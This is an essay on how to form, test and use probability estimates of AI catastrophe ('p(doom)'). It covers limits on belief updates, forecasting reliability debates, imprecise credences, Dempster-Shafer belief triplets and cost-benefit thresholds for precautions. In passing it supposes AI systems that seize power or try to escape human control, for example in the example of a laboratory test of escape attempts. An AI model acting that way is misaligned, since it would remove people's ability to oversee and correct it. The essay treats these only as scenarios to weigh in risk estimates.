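Someone who puts the risk at 1% can give herself at most a 50% chance of ever putting it at 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. Ben settled on about 1 in 10,000 for human extinction. If he thinks there is even a 5% chance that he'll one day say 1%, his current estimate is too low, because it allows at most a 1% chance of that. Carlsmith's estimates are exactly at the limit. If his first three steps all came true, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 24.7%, which is 4.8 times as high, and he gives those three steps a 20.8% chance, or 1 in 4.8.

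There is no comparable limit on how confidently a person can expect her estimate to fall. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can be up to 97% sure that her estimate will one day be below 2.5%, since most small dangers pass.

By this rule, when Robins's estimate was 3.38%, he should have seen at most a 19% chance of it ever reaching 17.42%. Carlsmith, at 5%, should have seen at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. Neither rise proves that the earlier estimate was unreasonable. Events with a 19% chance happen often, and Robins's estimate rose mostly because he changed his formula. If everyone in a large group had multiplied their estimate by five, that would be more suspicious, but they would have been reacting to much the same news, so their rises would be closer to one surprise than to a hundred independent ones.

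### A diary that moves too much

Credences that go back and forth are harder to excuse. Take someone who goes from 20% to 30%, back to 20%, and so on. The rise multiplies her credence by 1.5, so its chance is at most 2/3. For the fall, look at her credence that there will be no catastrophe. It goes from 70% to 80%, so the chance is at most 70/80, or 7/8. One complete swing has a chance of at most 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, and ten of them in a row at most

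(7/12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.46%.

Fewer than one consistent person in two hundred should therefore have ten swings. Anyone who expects to spend next year drifting between two moods about AI is expecting something she should consider almost impossible.

In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for movements of every size. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and 0 at certainty. They measure movement by the squared change in p. For a consistent person who goes from p₀ to p₁, the expected movement is

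E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²,

because the average of p₁ is p₀. The expected fall in uncertainty is

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²,

which is the same thing. In Carlsmith's example both come to 0.0256. The equality holds for any number of periods added together, so on average people should move only as much as they learn.

Suppose Omar writes down his p(doom) every week for a year. He starts and ends at 10%, but switches 26 times between 10% and 20%. Each switch adds 0.1² = 0.01, so his total movement is 0.26. His uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at both the start and the end, so on balance he has learned nothing. Becoming certain would have reduced it by only 0.09, which is also the total movement he should have expected between the first week and the day he learns the answer. His movement in one year was nearly three times that.

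The test concerns averages, so one diary's result could be bad luck. But the 26 changes make 13 complete swings, each with a chance of at most 4/9, so the chance of that many swings was at most about 1 in 38,000.

The problem with the diary may be noise in the entries rather than Omar's belief. Perhaps he has been at about 15% all year and writes 10% or 20% depending on his mood. If every entry contains independent noise with variance v, the squared difference between two entries is larger by 2v on average, even when his belief doesn't change. Omar can measure this by answering twice in some weeks, a few days apart, with no news in between and without looking at his first answer. If each entry is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, half of the pairs will differ, and their average squared difference will be 0.005. Over 52 weeks that adds up to 0.26, which is all of his movement. In that case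 he should average his entries and stop worrying about them.

If the paired answers nearly always agree, his belief really is swinging. He may be convinced by whichever side he read last, and treat an argument he has known for years as if it were new. Averaging would give him a steadier number but wouldn't stop his belief from swinging. He would do better to write down both arguments and decide once how much weight each deserves. Carlsmith's own estimate ranged from 1% to 10% with his mood, which raises the same question. Of people who start at 1%, at most one in ten should ever really come to believe 10%.

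The test can't detect the opposite fault, moving too little, when nobody would survive the event. Suppose someone starts at 10%, expects no warning, and lowers her number one percentage point at a time as the years pass without a disaster. After ten steps she is at zero. Her uncertainty has fallen by 0.09 and her movement is only 0.001, so she seems to have moved far too little. But she may have updated correctly. The missing movement belongs to the one case in ten where her credence would have jumped to 100%, and nobody would be left to read her record.

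### Fear of systems that don't exist yet

Carlsmith came to think that his 5% estimate was too low partly by imagining his future self. His own six steps implied that his estimate should rise to 7.9% once someone could build AI that plans and understands power as well as people do. But when he pictured himself facing the finished systems, he expected to be much more frightened than a 7.9% risk would justify.

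When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him, but for years he still felt that life would stay normal, and he took this feeling as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He has since come to trust it less. Recruits may know that some of their friends will die in the war and still not feel it until they reach the trenches. Similarly, a patient who has always known she is mortal can be devastated by a scan. Carlsmith concludes that people may feel calm simply because a danger is far off in time, which doesn't make it any safer. He takes the point from Grace, who remarked that being abstract is a property of our minds and not of the world.

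Suppose he predicts that he'll be afraid enough on that day to put the risk at 20%, and thinks there is a 65% chance the day will come by 2070. Then his estimate should already be at least 13%, since 0.65 × 20% = 13%. He can keep the 5%, the 65% and the 20% only if he thinks his future self will be overreacting.

A nervous flyer knows that at the first turbulence she'll put the chance of a crash at 10%. She shouldn't believe 10% when she boards, because she has felt the same fear on fifty flights and landed every time. Her fear is evidence of danger only if it would be weaker without any danger. If Carlsmith would be frightened 90% of the time by systems that are going to destroy him and 30% of the time by harmless ones, feeling frightened should raise his estimate from 7.9% to about 20%. But then he can't be sure today that he will be frightened. If he is certain to be frightened either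 way, neither predicting the fear nor feeling it should change his estimate.

The exercise can reveal a disagreement between two judgments Carlsmith already holds, the product of the six numbers he chose and what he thinks when he takes the premise seriously. He sided with the second. That was reasonable if the picture made him attend to an argument he had been discounting, but not if it only made the danger vivid. Vivid pictures can lead people to overestimate a danger, as when a film about sharks makes them afraid to swim, or to underestimate it.

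Nadia can find out which kind of gut she has by forecasting her own worry, because she will be around to see whether the forecast comes true. She could write down today that she expects to put the risk at 15% once AI can do her whole job. If AI can do it by 2030 and she then puts the risk at 40%, having learned nothing else that surprised her, she'll know that she discounts dangers she can't yet picture.

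## How much weight can such a number bear in a decision?

A credence can pass every consistency check and still be a poor reason for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case for keeping such numbers out of government. The two Princeton computer scientists don't object to companies or private individuals using them, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch doesn't qualify. They say a forecaster needs similar past cases, a trustworthy model of how the event would happen, or a record of good forecasts to persuade a sceptic. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe have none of these.

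### Past cases, models and records

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

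We can sometimes estimate a risk without past cases. A commenter on the post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They know enough physics to be very worried. The post's author replies that those inhabitants agree about the physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. If both sides' theories predict the present equally well, another year without a disaster favours neither, and everyone stays near the number they started with.

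That reply has some support. When concerned and skeptical forecasters looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, the best question they found would have narrowed the 25-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. But while this is a reason to expect the disagreement to last, it isn't a reason to prefer the low numbers to the high ones.

Another problem is the model used to produce the number. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust an impact would throw up. Nobody has anything similar for AI. Even plentiful data may not be enough, as titotal shows with a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years.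 But this assumes the curve holds for death tolls ten million times larger than any in the data, and a very slight bend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

Governments still have to decide without a tested model, and leaving AI alone also relies on an untested view of what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it is a weaker argument against funding research, and it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

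Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and about 17% of them happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1% and so overstates every risk smaller than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such a bias.

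This claim is too strong, because only one in a hundred forecasts in the example concerns a tiny risk. If we tested the cautious forecaster on rare events alone, a few hundred questions could reveal her error, just as 300 forecasts without a single hit would cast doubt on Ruth's 1%. The main difficulty is finding that many independent rare events that are similar enough to an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule penalizes near-zero forecasts so heavily when the event happens that anyone with a wide range of estimates does best to report a number towards the high end. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible. The median is 0.55%, but she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 2.8%. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by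 her "true belief". For a decision, however, she needs the mean, because a one-in-four chance that the risk is 10% adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, even if the other possible values are tiny.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's p(doom) is among the highest anyone has given in public, but he wishes people would stop asking for it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people exchange the number like an astrological sign, to show what kind of person they are.

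One of his objections is that you can't tell from the number what the person giving it expects people to do about the danger. Ruth's 12% already allowed for strict controls, and her estimate under present policy was 16%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a starker example, a large asteroid on course for the Earth. Someone sure that people would deflect it could put the risk near zero, but it would be a terrible mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it.

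With asteroids, we can at least ask how large the risk would be if nobody did anything. The reader doubts that this question makes sense for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell better products. Probabilities can still help us judge a precaution, because we only need to compare the risk with and without it, assuming everything else goes as we expect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread describes thinking this way all the time, for example about how the danger would change if a responsible company had a three-year lead.

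Yudkowsky also objects that people who give the same number can have very different models of what will happen. One person at 20% might fear that an AI system will suddenly seize power, while another might fear that people will gradually hand every important decision to AI. They would want quite different laws. This is a good reason to also ask people what they expect to happen, but any short summary of an opinion, such as "I'm very worried", has the same fault.

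He is right that most people lack training in calibration. But the course that Kelly and Mandel studied didn't make analysts better at judging how much they knew, so a trained person's p(doom) may be no better than an untrained person's. He also says that forcing an intuition into numbers may damage the intuition, which is why he avoids doing it. No experiment described so far tests that. Anyone who notices it happening could write down their reasons before the number.

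Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy that is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several commenters found this harder to answer. They didn't know whether he meant a national policy, an international treaty or a policy for the staff of a few laboratories. They also didn't know whether a policy that leaves a 10% risk of extinction counts as preventing it, or whether the risk has to be as low as 1%. He would have to use probabilities to settle the second question.

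### Modesty that produces large errors

Some of titotal's explanations for the huge spread of estimates concern how people arrive at a number, so a careful person can watch for them. One is that a small probability has no natural bounds. When you guess the population of Tanzania, you know it is between ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong you can be. A small probability could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 billion, and you can't tell from the question that your guess is far off.

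A mistaken kind of humility can also inflate an estimate. In titotal's example, somebody asks Ed how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Ed has treated his own ignorance as evidence for the eruption. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject can still be right to think a particular event extremely unlikely.

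Anyone whose p(doom) is 5% may have arrived at it the way Ed did. They can't look up the answer as he could, but they can check whether they would also say 5% for other disasters they know nothing about. If they would, their 5% reflects what they consider a polite answer more than it reflects the risk from AI.

Estimates also spread. When a respected thinker says 5%, others start from that figure, and it soon looks like the moderate consensus. titotal suspects that if the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the consensus instead. People can easily guard against this by writing down their own answer before looking at anyone else's, though few who follow the debate can still do so.

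titotal concludes that these estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That may be true of a bare number in a headline. But people who give up numbers will describe the risk in words, and words have errors of their own.

### How people read "highly unlikely"

In *The Precipice*, Ord defends using numbers by pointing out that some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one chance in four and others one in fifty. The phrase also changes its meaning with the stakes, because people use it for risks they think they can ignore. And it doesn't help anyone compare two "highly unlikely" risks when one is a hundred times larger than the other.

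Intelligence agencies learned long ago that people can attach very different probabilities to the same words. In 1951, American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later reported that when 23 NATO officers put percentages on similar phrases, their answers differed widely for many of them.

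Defining a probability phrase doesn't ensure that people read it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from its reports and found that they read both phrases as closer to 50% than defined, even with the definitions in front of them. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentences included the numbers.

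Carlsmith ends his report by calling the danger "disturbingly substantive". A year later, his estimate had more than doubled. He could still have used the same phrase, and a reader who had only the phrase would not have known that he had changed his mind.

In *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, seafloor cites Ord's complaint that a "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. An honest estimate for something unprecedented would be about that wide, seafloor replies, so the vague phrase may be as accurate as anyone can be. But someone who believes that could state the range as "1% to 99%", which would let others ask why it excludes 0.1%.

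Numbers don't solve the problem completely, since listeners have to interpret them too. Lina Khan offered 15% as an optimist's answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. But because Khan gave a number, they could say how far their view was from hers. If she had said "a low risk", they might have thought she agreed with them.

### A range instead of a number

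A person who finds 10% too precise can say "between 3% and 20%". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends this to most people, because a range expresses uncertainty and still uses units everyone shares. Some philosophers go further and hold that a rational person's credence can itself be a range, such as 17% to 67% for the chance of rolling a star on CSET's half-seen die.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational person has an imprecise credence. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that AI will do most paid work by 2045. Someone offers you bet A and then, whether or not you take it, bet B.

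| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking if your credence in H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | anything |

Anyone with a single credence takes at least one of the bets, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%. If your credence is instead the range from 30% to 70%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to turn each one down. You may therefore refuse both and miss the $5 you were certain to gain by taking both. Elga argues that no plausible rule for acting on ranges prevents this.

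You could always act on the midpoint of your range, but then only the midpoint would affect your decisions. Elga first thought that this rule would make you bet exactly like someone with sharp credences. In his errata, he accepts a correction from the philosopher Sarah Moss and adds that it makes the rule look even worse. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe through an accident or through a war, but not both. You think that at most one of these dangers is real and that its probability is at most 20%. Your range is then 0% to 20% for the accident, for the war and for a catastrophe of either kind, so all three midpoints are 10%. You would pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the accident happens and $10 for a similar ticket on the war. You would also sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if either happens. The payouts cancel out in every case, so you are certain to lose $10.

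Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga assumes too much. For example, you might compare whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability in your range, so you never choose a plan that refuses both. This argument is weaker once you have refused bet A, because bet B is then the same bet it would have been if A had never been offered, and it is odd that the earlier offer should oblige you to take B.

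Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has shown sharp credences to be better in this respect. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats a range of credences as a case of vagueness, just as no precise number of hairs marks the point at which a man becomes bald. A standard view of vagueness would then explain the bets neatly. Whichever precise credence in the range we choose, at least one bet is worth taking, so you should definitely take one, although there is no fact about which one.

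Philosophers haven't settled this question, but whoever is right, a government should assess measures in combination as well as singly. If its estimate of the probability of catastrophe spans a wide range, it might reject a safety measure because it isn't worthwhile at the low end, and reject an investment in AI because it isn't worthwhile at the high end, even if doing both would be worthwhile throughout the range.

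### Two people at 10%

Leila and Tom both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Next year an independent laboratory will publish the results of a test of whether the best AI systems try to escape human control, and both think there is a one-in-three chance of a bad result.

| | After a bad result | After a good result | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 12% | 9% | ⅓ × 12% + ⅔ × 9% = 10% |
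| Tom | 28% | 1% | ⅓ × 28% + ⅔ × 1% = 10% |

Leila's credence is more resilient, meaning new evidence would move it less. As with Critch's coin toss and party guest, the urn comparison can't distinguish the two credences. A self-survey may not distinguish them either, because it measures how much a person's answers vary without new evidence.

Ord says something like how resilient his estimates are. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about 1 in 10, and warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* takes this to mean that Ord doubted new information would move him further than that. A factor of three also fits his aim of giving the right order of magnitude, since the halfway point between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale is a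 factor of √10, or about 3.2, from each. The post itself expresses surprise that Ord's margin was so small, and considers an error of a factor of ten or more possible even after years of work.

High resilience isn't always a sign of good evidence. Leila may have read everything and found that the arguments balance. Or she may accept the argument, made in the post about unprecedented catastrophes, that no evidence available before the event could distinguish between the rival theories. In that case her number would hardly move, even though she knows very little. People who say "10%, and I don't expect to change my mind" should say which reason applies to them.

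### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at CSET, proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts report such ignorance separately. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence. An expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe; N, the strength of the evidence against it; and I, ignorance, the share that the evidence leaves open. Lohn calls C the Belief in a catastrophe and 1 − N its Plausibility. The probability is C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

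Suppose three experts all say "10%" but have different things in mind.

| What the expert means | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the odds, and they are 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| I know little, but most of it is reassuring | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 10% |
| I have slight evidence for it and none against | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 100% |

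A minister would want to know which of the first two experts she was listening to. The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The expert has only slight evidence for a catastrophe, but the formula turns it into certainty because there is no evidence against one. Lohn suggests that some people who speak of probability mean Belief, and for them it is better not to calculate a probability.

Lohn uses the triplets to reexamine the skeptical and concerned forecasters. The skeptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities would then be 0.1% and 25%, a factor of 250 apart, even though both see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody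 has asked them for triplets.

The theory also has rules for combining experts. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If we instead read the experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

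Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so each expert's estimate counts as independent evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from 1%, their answers would be strong evidence for one, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into 81%. Using these rules on p(doom) therefore requires knowing where the experts started. It also requires independent evidence, and most experts on AI have read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average and would give a number between 15% and 20%.

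Lohn admits that no rule is always right, that some produce paradoxes, and that people may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility because they have practised less. The brief's practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking for the probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Those questions would take a minister two minutes and would often be worth asking. But the answers don't settle what she should do when the Belief is 1% and the Plausibility 91%.

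### When does a precaution pay?

Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without it, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c the cost of the precaution. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × p × L, so it pays if

p > 10c/L.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American agencies use. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, not counting future generations. Suppose also that an adviser has carried out a self-survey, and her answers for the probability of the catastrophe range from 1% to 30%.

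| Cost of the precaution | Pays if p is above | What the survey implies |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Take it: even her lowest answer is high enough |
| $80 trillion | 10% | Depends on which answer she uses |
| $400 trillion | 50% | Reject it: even her highest answer is too low |

In the first and last rows, the thirtyfold difference between her answers doesn't matter, so she can stop refining her estimate and make the decision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on a case like the first row's when it argues that precautions are urgent if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving. On these figures, a $1 trillion precaution would break even if that technology then had a one-in-eight chance of killing everyone, since 1% × 12.5% = 0.125%.

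However, the survey shows only how much her answers vary, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Her lowest answer is eight times the first threshold, which leaves room for an error of nearly that size, but changing the answer format can have a larger effect. Ben's answer fell by a factor of 100, from 1% to 1 in 10,000, when he used a larger urn. At 1 in 10,000, even the $1 trillion precaution fails. She should repeat part of the survey in another format before she treats the first row as settled.

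In the middle row, the decision can depend even on how she summarises her answers. Suppose they were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 18, 20, 25 and 30%. The precaution is worth taking by the mean, which is 11.3%, but not by the median (8%) or the geometric mean of odds (7.7%). As in Nadia's self-survey, she should use one of the lower figures if her answers differ only because her mood varies, and the mean if they reflect different views of AI that might each be correct. In the second case her high answers matter most, and Carlsmith likewise says that swings towards higher risk in his own estimate may be especially worrying.

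Ruth must also use her estimate of p under present policy, because that is the risk the precaution would reduce. This estimate is 16%, while her overall estimate is 12%. If the precaution cost $112 trillion, the threshold would be 14%, so she would accept the precaution using the first estimate but mistakenly reject it using the second.

The other numbers in the formula can be just as uncertain. If the precaution might remove between 2% and 20% of the risk, the middle threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 5%. If the precaution increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, it wouldn't be justified at any p, and a higher p would make it worse. And if L includes every person who might ever live, the threshold becomes so small that almost any precaution is justified at almost any p. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite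 reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Someone who accepts such a large L doesn't need a self-survey, because no plausible answer could change the decision.

Resilience matters most near the threshold. For the $80 trillion precaution, Leila and Tom are both exactly at 10%, so they expect to gain nothing by taking it today. But they could wait for next year's test and take it only if the result is bad. A bad result would move Tom to 28%, making the precaution worth 0.1 × 28% × $8,000 trillion − $80 trillion = $144 trillion to him. He gives that result a one-in-three chance, so waiting is worth $48 trillion. For Leila, who would move only to 12%, waiting is worth about $5 trillion. Both should subtract the cost of the added risk from a year without the precaution. If that cost is $10 trillion, Tom should wait for the test, but Leila has no reason to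 wait, even though her p(doom) is the same as his.
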